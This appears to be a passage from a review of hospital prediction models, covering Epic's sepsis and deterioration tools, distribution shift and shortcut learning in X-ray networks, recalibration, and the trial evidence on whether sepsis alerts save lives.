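| Sepsis cases excluded | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site and on every measure. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14%. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90. That is much higher than Kamran and colleagues found for version 1, although the two studies defined sepsis differently.

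A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of sepsis cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or get many more false alerts.

The exclusions also inflate the 60%. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a visit if the patient has no result yet from a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour without a result. If all of them count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Many of these patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that staff needed no alert, so the practical loss could be smaller.

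Staff at all four sites received the alerts during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient qualify as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that recorded sepsis rates did not rise after the switch and that staff had already been getting alerts from version 1.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from staff while they ran a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, 0.94 under the one Medicare uses to grade hospitals, and 0.85 under one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. The model did best in the emergency department and worst in intensive care, where nearly everyone is seriously ill.

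Counting only scores from before doctors ordered cultures or antibiotics made little or no difference, but counting only those from before the first lactate order cut the Sepsis-3 figure to 0.75. This may be because Version 2 still relies partly on doctors' suspicions, or because the patients left in that comparison were harder to tell apart.

False alerts remained common. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and about one flag in nine was correct. At every threshold, at most half of its flags were correct.

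Many hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. According to Wong and colleagues, Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals between them, were using it, up from 78 organisations three months earlier. More than 100 organisations still used version 1, down from 125. Local training may be an obstacle for small hospitals, because Epic recommends using at least 35,000 past encounters. Even so, accuracy does not seem to be a reason to keep version 1.

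### Counting patients or counting scores

The AUROCs for version 2 in the previous section use encounter-level scoring, which counts each patient once, usually by their highest score before sepsis began. Prediction-level scoring compares each score with what happened in the next few hours.

Suppose a patient's score is above the threshold for two hours on the first morning, falls, and rises above it again four hours before sepsis begins on the third day. Encounter-level scoring counts one correctly flagged patient. Prediction-level scoring with an eight-hour horizon counts the eight high scores from the first morning as false alarms and only the high scores from the last four hours as correct. A patient who never develops sepsis but has 40 high scores counts as one false alarm at the encounter level and 40 at the prediction level.

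*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to the same 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital group in the Boston area. Version 2 was running silently there, without local training. At the encounter level, its AUROC was 0.86, and a threshold of 25 produced about six false alerts for each true one. For the prediction-level test, the researchers repeated the same check every hour, starting two hours after admission. They took each patient's highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for each true one.

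Both results can be correct because they measure different things. Encounter-level scoring measures whether the model flags the right patients at some point before they become septic, which is useful to a hospital deciding whom to put on a watch list. Prediction-level scoring measures whether a patient with a high score now is likely to become septic soon, which a nurse needs to know when an alert arrives.

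Tuttle and colleagues also argue that the encounter-level method is biased in the model's favour. For patients with sepsis, their version considers only the eight hours before onset, so it leaves out earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis usually went home within a few hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm.

But bias may also have made the 0.62 for version 1 somewhat too low. In the data that Kamran and colleagues used, patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, and any high score during that time counted against the model. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, so there was far less time for a high score to count in the model's favour.

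The gap between the two methods was smaller in other studies. With a 12-hour horizon, Wong and colleagues got prediction-level AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with an eight-hour horizon. Both studied locally trained models, which may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay before averaging, so the model's score did not benefit from sepsis being most common soon after arrival.

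The studies' findings on staff workload are more consistent. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours, or four to eight to find one case over the whole stay.

Hospitals often reduce the number of alerts by muting further ones about the same patient for several hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the prediction-level AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. Patients who go on to develop sepsis often trigger an alert too early, and muting then suppresses a later alert that would have come closer to onset. How much harm this does depends on how staff respond to the early alert, because they may not need another if they watch the patient closely afterwards.

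### Epic's other prediction tools

Epic's first sepsis model was not representative of all the company's prediction tools. Patel and colleagues searched for independent tests of these tools up to August 2025 and included 22 studies. They pooled the results for five tools and compared them with Epic's own figures.

| Tool | Outcome it predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in independent tests |
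|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis model, version 1 | Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration index | Unplanned transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Readmission model | Unplanned return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| End-of-life care index | Death within a year | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| No-show model | Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The sepsis figure comes from 11 sites, nine of them in the study of networked hospitals. It also leaves out the study with an AUROC of 0.83, so it may be slightly too low. But even the upper end of its confidence interval, 0.70, is well below Epic's range.

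The deterioration index performed almost exactly as claimed across seven studies with about 543,000 patients. This may be because intensive-care transfers and deaths have clear times in the record, so Epic and its testers had less room to disagree about what counted. That can't be the whole explanation, since the end-of-life index fell well short of its claimed performance even though death is just as clear an outcome there.

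The deterioration index's performance also varied between groups of patients, from an AUROC of 0.63 in a small group with COVID-19 to 0.85 at one hospital in the Yale New Haven system. In the Yale New Haven study, which covered seven hospitals, a threshold of 41 identified half of the patients who deteriorated, and 6% of the alerts were correct.

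## Why does a model that works in one hospital fail in another?

Epic gave every hospital the same first version of its sepsis model, yet the model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine of them. A trained model is a fixed rule for turning inputs into a score, so its accuracy can change when the data it is used on differ from the data it was trained on. Any such difference is called distribution shift.

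### What can change

Let x stand for everything the model receives about a patient, such as age, blood results or the pixels of an X-ray, and let y record whether the patient has the condition. A hospital's patients then follow a joint probability distribution, which factorises in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

P(x) is how often each kind of patient turns up, P(y) is how common the condition is, and P(y|x) is the chance that a patient with a particular record has the condition. A shift can start in any of these.

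Suppose a hospital opens a geriatric ward. P(x) changes, because more of its patients are over 80. If an 80-year-old with a given set of results is as likely to have sepsis as before, P(y|x) stays the same. The model's risk estimates remain correct as long as its training data included enough people of that age.

Pneumonia becomes more common during a flu wave, so P(y), the probability that a patient has it, rises. Pneumonia looks much the same on an X-ray in January as in July, so P(x|y), the probability of a particular X-ray given pneumonia, barely changes. By Bayes' theorem, P(y|x), the probability of pneumonia given that X-ray, must then rise too. A faint shadow on the lung is therefore more likely to be pneumonia in January than in July, and a model trained on July's patients will underestimate the risk.

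P(y|x) can also change while the patients stay the same. In some hospitals doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, and in others nurses test everyone in the emergency department. A lactate order is therefore a danger sign in the first kind of hospital but means very little in the second.

A change in prevalence is enough to alter how useful an alert is. Here is the system from the opening section, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, checking 10,000 patients at three hospitals:

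| Prevalence | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 990 | 6% |
| 3% | 180 | 970 | 16% |
| 10% | 600 | 900 | 40% |

The table holds sensitivity and specificity fixed, but they usually change when the software moves, because each is an average over different kinds of patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system catches 80% of severe cases and 40% of mild ones. Among patients without the condition, it correctly gives no alert for 95% of those who are otherwise healthy and 80% of those with a chronic illness. If half the cases are severe and two-thirds of the patients without the condition are otherwise healthy, sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 90%. At a second hospital, only a quarter of the cases are severe and only a third of the patients without the condition are otherwise healthy. The system performs as well as before on each kind of patient,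 but its overall sensitivity falls to 50% and its specificity to 85%. If prevalence is 10% at both hospitals, the PPV falls from 40% to 27%.

### Shortcuts in X-rays

Some patterns predict the label only because of how somebody collected the data. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut.

In the classic demonstration of this failure, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York to detect pneumonia. They tested the networks on patients from those two hospitals who were not in the training data, and on X-rays from a third source in Indiana. The three collections held 158,323 X-rays in total.

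| Trained on | AUROC on held-back patients from the training source | AUROC at the other large hospital | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

When tested on each hospital separately, the network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.733 at the NIH and 0.805 at Mount Sinai, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. It looked much better than them on the combined X-rays because it could tell the hospitals apart. Pneumonia was the label on 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1% of the NIH ones, so ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gives an AUROC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs. Another network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two. One clue was the metal token that technicians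 place in a corner of the image to mark left or right, although most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients that differed only in each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 at the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had it, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia, but a gap that size is very unlikely to be chance.

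Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams created an extreme form of the same problem by taking X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted infection perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using a collection of 408 X-rays from journal figures and websites for infected patients and the NIH's collection of 112,120 for uninfected ones. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

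The researchers then edited the X-rays. Swapping the left-right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays multiplied the uninfected patient's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million, far more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the X-ray also raised the odds, because they tended to appear there in infected patients' X-rays. Simpler networks had the same weakness, as did networks trained on the Spanish X-rays, even though the infected and uninfected patients in that dataset came from the same region.

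DeGrave and colleagues point out that a network can pass external validation while relying on certain shortcuts. Networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back, at hospitals that were not in their training data. If one of these is correlated with infection everywhere, a network that relies on it will do well in the external test too.

Some shortcuts come from treatment. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that accuracy fell on two large public collections when the researchers excluded images with drains. A network that has learned to spot drains identifies patients doctors have already treated, much as Epic's first sepsis model picked up antibiotic orders.

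Developers can remove a shortcut they know about. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a network whose training penalised any dependence on the direction of the X-ray. The network did better at an outside hospital than a standard one. Careful data collection also helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for differences in sharpness and contrast in four sets of COVID-19 X-rays, and found both in the set assembled by computer scientists but neither in the three curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that adding more images does not necessarily help, and offers developers free software for finding such problems before training.

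### Local habits and changing practice

Similar differences exist inside a single hospital. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards made no errors on 6,254 portable X-rays. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41% against 33%), so a pneumonia model could gain accuracy by identifying which machine took the X-ray. The researchers noticed the difference between the images only when they went through them by hand.

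Labels also vary between sites. The software that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. This standard was looser than the one used for the other two collections, and it partly explains the 34% figure. Duke University's sepsis researchers count a patient as septic only if a doctor ordered a blood culture. Under that definition, if two hospitals have identical patients, the one whose doctors order more cultures will record more sepsis.

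Practice also changes over time at the same hospital, which researchers call drift. A laboratory buys new analysers, doctors start testing earlier under a new guideline, or a new virus arrives. Drift does not always make a model perform worse. *Machine learning for early detection of sepsis* reports that a model Duke's team trained on patients from 2014 and 2015 had a higher AUROC on patients from 2018 than on the earlier patients (0.94 against 0.88).

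An older and much simpler model also held up well. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an alert built on data from emergency visits from 2006 to 2008, using five inputs: blood pressure, temperature, age, heart rate and white cell count. On visits from 2009 and 2010, a period that included the H1N1 flu pandemic, the alert caught 76% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% of the other patients. The model may have lasted because a temperature reading means much the same thing from one year to the next, whereas the meaning of a test order or billing code may change.

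### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models trained in the same way on the same data often fail in different ways, which shortcuts and shifts alone don't explain. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trace this to underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the training data equally well and the training process picks one of them arbitrarily.

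Models that give identical scores at one hospital can disagree at another. Suppose a model counts each of two warning signs, A and B, as 1 if present and 0 if absent, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results. In the training hospital, every patient has both signs or neither. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 all give a score of 2 to patients with both signs and 0 to the rest, so no test at that hospital can tell the three models apart. At a new hospital, a patient has A but not B, and the models give scores of 2, 0 and 1.

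Neural networks that differ only in their random starting values can perform similarly on familiar data but differently on new data. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and changed only the random values at the start of the last stage of training. The copies' AUROCs varied significantly more on photographs from a new type of camera than on the standard test set. Two of the copies had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new type. In a similar test of a model for skin conditions, the copies' accuracy on one skin type varied by more than chance would easily explain, although the researchers call that result exploratory.

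When a company retrains its product, the new version may behave differently from the old one at a particular hospital, even if both got the same test score.

### Which models have held up

Duke's sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, is the best recent example of a model that performed well at other hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, ran it on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The model achieved an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 at every site without retraining.

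Part of that high score probably comes from the choice of patients. The original Duke test covered people in hospital, while the Summa test covered nearly every adult who came to an emergency department and stayed for at least an hour. Many of those adults must have been easy to tell from patients with sepsis. The researchers, several of them from Duke, also used Duke's definition of sepsis. The model's inputs include the medicines a patient has received, so some of its warnings may have come after a doctor already suspected sepsis, as with Epic's model.

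The preprint *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* reports figures that matter more to staff. With the threshold set so that 20% of alerts were correct (a PPV of 20%), the model caught 76% of sepsis cases at the largest site, on average about four hours ahead. At Green, a small stand-alone department, it caught only 27% at the same PPV, even though its AUROC there was the highest of the four sites. Sepsis was probably rarer at Green, which lowers the PPV without affecting the AUROC. The preprint gives two conflicting counts of daily alerts at the largest site for a PPV of 20%, 7 and 29, and the higher one fits the number of sepsis cases better.

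*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) found that a commercial model for children was less accurate in two emergency departments of a large children's health system than the vendor had reported. The researchers attribute the gap to local differences in workflows, record-keeping and patients. Their test was also stricter, because it took into account the alert threshold in use and when each alert reached staff, so distribution shift may not explain the whole drop. Sepsis occurred in only 0.34% of visits, and at that rate the system in the table above would have a PPV of about 2%.

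Even so, in a before-and-after comparison, children with sepsis received fluids 17 minutes sooner once the alert was live. They also received antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though that difference was of borderline statistical significance. Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4% of sepsis cases, but chance could explain the difference.

The newest study tested a model for delirium, the sudden confusion that often affects older people in hospital. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study, which appeared in *JAMA Network Open*. Mount Sinai Hospital's model, which draws partly on the text of clinical notes, ran live at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside, without retraining. Its AUROC was 0.91 there and 0.94 at the original hospital. Staff detected delirium in 9% of Morningside patients before launch and 20% after. About a quarter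 of the model's flags were correct, and the study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

Two features of the study make its result less impressive. The hospitals belong to one health system, so they may share record-keeping habits. Staff also may have influenced the measured accuracy through screening. *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, an earlier study at the original hospital, reports that staff used the model to choose whom to screen and that detection rose fourfold. If staff look harder for delirium in flagged patients, they will find more of it in those patients and miss more in others, making the model look more accurate than it is.

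Intensive-care models have transferred less well to new hospitals. *Predicting ICU Delirium with a Regularized Logistic Regression Model* cites two that lost accuracy on outside data, and the review *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* describes another. *Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* reports that a sepsis model Moor and colleagues built on 136,478 intensive-care admissions in the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland also lost accuracy, despite the variety of its training data.

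| Model | AUROC at home | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis Watch | 0.88 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Mount Sinai delirium model | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Moor and colleagues' sepsis model, intensive care | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| PRIDE delirium model, intensive care | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Model for delirium in sepsis, intensive care | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Delirium model for older patients, intensive care | about 0.85 | 0.74–0.78 |

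The six models are too few to support a general rule and were not chosen at random, but the pattern is plausible. Nearly everyone in intensive care is seriously ill, so a model there has to rely on finer distinctions, which are more likely to depend on how a particular unit measures and treats its patients. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) also notes that reported accuracy varies with the setting and the type of validation, and that most of the evidence is retrospective.

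### What a hospital can adjust

The cheapest repair is recalibration, which corrects the predicted risks and leaves the rest of the model alone. If only the prevalence has changed, from π₁ to π₂, Bayes' theorem gives the correction exactly:

new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] ÷ [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

Suppose a model built where 3% of patients had the condition predicts a 20% risk for a patient, which is odds of 0.25. At a hospital where 10% have the condition, the overall odds of having it are 3.59 times higher, so the patient's odds become 0.25 × 3.59, or 0.90, which is a risk of 47%.

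When more than the prevalence has changed, analysts usually fit two numbers, a and b, to local patients whose outcomes they know:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds)

Here a moves all the risks up or down together, and b spreads them out or pulls them closer. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order of risk, so the AUROC cannot change. Recalibration can therefore make the predicted risks match observed rates again, but it cannot restore a model's lost ability to rank patients. Moving the alert threshold cannot restore it either. Some developers supply the correction themselves. For example, the Mayo Delirium Prediction tool comes in an original and a recalibrated version. Venturini, Schmutz Gelsomino and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on Swiss inpatients in *Retrospective external validation of the Mayo Delirium Prediction tool*.

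Ranking patients better requires local fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on the hospital's own records, or full retraining. There is little evidence on how much performance this recovers. Moor and colleagues improved their sepsis model's results at outside hospitals by fine-tuning it on a small set of local patients, but it still did worse than where it was developed, according to Valan and colleagues. The improvement in Epic's second version can't all be attributed to local training, because Epic also changed the method and the definition of sepsis. Tufts Medicine did no local training, yet its encounter-level AUROC was within the range of the four health systems that did.

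Before launch, a hospital can also run a model silently, scoring current patients without showing staff the results and later comparing the scores with what happened to those patients. A silent trial can expose a broken data feed, show how many alerts a given threshold would produce, and let the hospital abandon a poor product before anyone relies on it, although it doesn't improve the model. Valan and colleagues recommend fixing the threshold only after such a trial, with front-line clinicians checking whether the flagged patients deserve attention.

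All of this is harder for a small hospital. Summa's smallest emergency department, Wadsworth, had 12,737 visits in two years. If 3.4% of them involved sepsis, the average for the whole system, a silent trial there would need about five months to measure a sensitivity of 60% to within 10 percentage points, and about 21 months to measure it to within 5. The department would take five and a half years to accumulate the 35,000 encounters that Epic recommends for local training. By then the oldest records might reflect practices the staff had abandoned. Small hospitals could pool their records, but the pneumonia network learned to recognise hospitals because its training data pooled hospitals with different disease rates.

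### One model for everyone, or one for each hospital?

Valan and colleagues see the Summa result as evidence that a well-built model can work in hospitals it wasn't trained on, and they point out that local tuning takes extra expertise, staff and computing. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a model can't be assumed to work in a new clinical setting, and that it must be tailored to each setting and tested there.

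The case for fitting a model to each hospital is strongest when P(y|x), the probability of an outcome given the same inputs, really differs between hospitals. If a lactate order indicates a different risk in Akron than in Boston, no single rule that uses it can be right in both places. A developer could make the model portable by leaving out lactate orders, but would lose information that is useful in each hospital.

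One argument against fitting a model to a single hospital is that much of what it learns there isn't useful. A pneumonia network trained and tested only at Mount Sinai could improve its score by recognising the wards' scanners, and its accuracy would drop when the hospital replaced them. Zech and colleagues therefore warn that building a model for a single site does not necessarily solve the problem, and favour tests on X-rays from a varied group of outside hospitals. A hospital that fits its own model also has to keep refitting it as practice changes. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* describes delirium software that ranked patients well at an outside hospital after local retraining, but questions whether health systems can maintain the skills, oversight and data quality that repeated retraining requires.

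Setting the threshold and recalibrating locally make sense on either view, because both require few resources and don't change how the model ranks patients. Retraining seems justified for a hospital that has tens of thousands of past encounters, staff who can repeat the work, and outside records to check the result against. For most small hospitals, a fixed model with local calibration seems better, if a silent trial shows that the model ranks their patients well.

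Local retraining also makes trials harder to interpret. If every hospital retrains the model, a randomised trial at one of them tests a version that no other hospital has. To learn whether the product helps patients in general, researchers would have to test the whole procedure, including retraining, at many hospitals.

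## Do sepsis and deterioration alerts save lives?

Some alerts probably save lives, but the evidence is weaker than the number of favourable reports suggests, because most of those reports come from hospitals that switched an alert on and compared patients without randomising them. In randomised trials, machine-learning sepsis alerts have led to patients getting antibiotics slightly earlier. The best randomised evidence of fewer deaths is for a deterioration alert, which warns that a patient may soon need intensive care or die, whatever the cause.

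### The favourable sepsis studies

The best-known result is for TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins University. It monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals, and the researchers analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. Staff had to open each alert and confirm or reject it. When they confirmed it within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, or 18.7% lower in relative terms, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*.

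A 2026 commentary, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, calls this study a "trial" that "showed reduced sepsis mortality". It was a cohort study, and every patient in the comparison had an alert. The groups differed in how soon somebody responded to it, which depends on the patient as well as on the staff.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients have sepsis and the alert has no effect. Half have a clear-cut illness, with a fever and an obvious infection, and 10% of them die. The other half have a confusing mixture of problems, and 20% of them die. Doctors promptly confirm 80% of the alerts for clear-cut cases and 40% for confusing ones.

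| | Clear-cut cases | Confusing cases | Death rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed promptly | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 13.3% |
| Not confirmed promptly | 100 patients, 10 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths | 17.5% |

In this example, a useless alert appears to cut deaths by 4.2 percentage points. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences between patients, such as age and blood results, as the TREWS team did. But the record may not show how puzzling a patient looked at the bedside, or whether the ward was so busy that all care was late. The bias could also make an alert look less effective than it is, if staff respond fastest for the patients who look worst.

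The size of the TREWS result is another reason for caution. Research mentioned earlier linked each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompt responses to the alerts brought antibiotics forward by about 1.8 hours. At 4% per hour, that should reduce deaths by about 7%, and an 18.7% reduction would require treatment about five hours earlier. Prompt attention may help in ways other than earlier antibiotics, but part of the 18.7% difference in deaths could well have existed without the alert.

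*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared sepsis deaths before and after two emergency departments in San Diego began using a model called COMPOSER. The model alerts nurses, who decide whether to call a doctor. If a patient's data differ too much from the training data, the software labels the case indeterminate and raises no alert. During the first five months of use, 9.5% of 1,152 patients with sepsis died. The researchers projected from earlier data that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER, which would have meant 22 more deaths.

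More than half of that difference comes from the statistical model's projection that deaths would rise, so the claimed benefit depends on that projection being right. The observed death rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points from 10.3% before launch, which chance could easily explain. The improvement was also significant at only one of the two hospitals.

Treatment also changed rather little. The share of patients who got antibiotics on time was 84.6%, against a projected 82.8%, a difference of about 21 patients. About 58 more patients than projected received the full recommended package of tests and treatments. If COMPOSER saved 22 lives solely by getting more patients the full package, the package must have saved more than one in three of those 58. Faster treatment of patients who would have met the time limits anyway might account for some of the 22.

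Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, pooled 18 studies that reported deaths and found a risk ratio of 0.81 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.91), meaning 19% fewer deaths with an alert. This is not an estimate for AI, because ten of the review's 22 studies tested alerts that staff raised by hand, for example by broadcasting a message in the department. Only one of the 22 was randomised.

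### What the sepsis trials found

That one trial tested Epic's first sepsis model by randomising 598 emergency patients whom the model had flagged. For about half, staff saw the flag and the system automatically notified a pharmacist, while the rest received standard care. The alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, according to Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The alert group also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days against 22.5).

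The result is encouraging, given how poorly this model did in accuracy tests. A mediocre alert may still speed up treatment if it reaches someone whose job is to get the drug to the patient. But 1.6 extra days at home is a surprisingly large benefit from starting treatment 42 minutes sooner, and a result from one hospital needs to be repeated elsewhere.

A cluster-randomised trial, which assigns groups instead of individual patients, tested another machine-learning alert in a Thai emergency department. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46, so the alert either mostly moved patients from just over an hour to just under it or helped a minority who would have waited much longer.

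Neither trial was large enough to show whether faster antibiotics prevented deaths. In the studies that Kim and colleagues pooled, 14% of patients died. If each hour matters as much as the 4% figure suggests, giving antibiotics 42 minutes sooner would cut that to about 13.6%. A conventional trial would need more than 200,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Boussina and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 142 patients in which a machine-learning sepsis alert reduced deaths, but in a trial that small, a few more or fewer deaths can change the result.

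By far the largest randomised test of sepsis screening used no machine learning. SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial in five Saudi hospitals, used qSOFA, a rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. An alert went out if at least two of the three were abnormal within 12 hours. According to the protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021), the software ran on every ward from the start, but staff saw its alerts only once their ward's turn came to receive them. Staff were given training with the alerts and were expected to acknowledge and document them, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

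The trial covered 60,055 admissions. After adjustment, screening was associated with a 15% lower risk of death in hospital within 90 days (risk ratio 0.85, 0.77 to 0.93), but the raw death rates were almost identical, at 3.2% with screening and 3.1% without. Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, points out that the benefit depends on how the statisticians modelled changes over time.

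SCREEN's analysis had to account for a lot of change, because the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021 and wards gained the alerts as the COVID-19 pandemic went on. Among patients admitted during screening, 11.8% had COVID-19 on arrival, compared with 5.2% of the others, and more had weakened immune systems. Adjusting for sicker patients could legitimately reveal a benefit that doesn't show in the raw rates. However, fewer patients met the qSOFA rule during screening (15% against 18%), so it isn't clear that they were sicker overall.

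If the adjusted result is right, three bedside measurements and trained staff can reduce deaths by about as much as machine learning appears to in the observational studies. A new model should then have to outperform a simple rule with the same training and follow-up, not just the absence of an alert. Without the adjusted result, there is no large-scale randomised evidence that sepsis alerts save lives.

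### Alerts for any kind of deterioration

Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, runs the Advance Alert Monitor programme on ordinary wards. Its model scores patients every hour, and nurses in a remote centre review the scores before anyone contacts the ward. Nineteen hospitals adopted the programme at different times, so researchers could compare 43,949 hospital stays that reached the alert level at hospitals with and without it. Taj and colleagues report that the adjusted risk ratio for death within 30 days was 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90), or three deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients.

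The staggered rollout makes this more convincing than a simple before-and-after study, but the order was not random, and a hospital that is ready early may also be improving in other ways.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used a cleverer design to study Epic's deterioration index at Stanford Hospital. There, a score of 65 sent an alert to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were supposed to meet and work through a checklist. A patient whose highest score was 64.8 is probably much like one whose highest score was 65.2, but only the second triggers an alert. Regression discontinuity uses that accident. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to the outcomes of those above it, then measure the gap where the lines meet the threshold:

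effect at 65 = lim(s↓65) E[Y | s] − lim(s↑65) E[Y | s]

Here s is the patient's highest score, and Y is 1 if the patient's care was escalated and 0 if not. E[Y | s] is the share of patients with that score whose care was escalated. If only the alert changes abruptly at 65, the gap is the effect of the alert and the meeting it prompts. Gallo and colleagues checked that patients' ages and other illnesses did not jump at the threshold, that scores did not bunch on one side of it, and that there was no significant gap before the alert went live.

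Escalations were 10.4 percentage points less common just above the alert threshold of 65, with a wide interval of 0.8 to 20.1. That estimate comes from 963 patients who scored within seven points of the threshold. When the researchers added patients more than nine points away, the interval included zero. Deaths differed by only 0.4 percentage points, but the study was far too small to rule out a meaningful effect in either direction. The method estimates the effect only for patients near the threshold, so it doesn't show what the alert did for someone with a score of 85.

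An escalation meant a cardiac arrest, a transfer to intensive care, or a call to the rapid response team, critical-care staff who come to the bedside when a ward patient worsens. Counting those calls as bad outcomes can mislead, because a nurse and doctor who have just met about a patient may see less need to call the team. The escalation rate would then fall even if the patient were no better.

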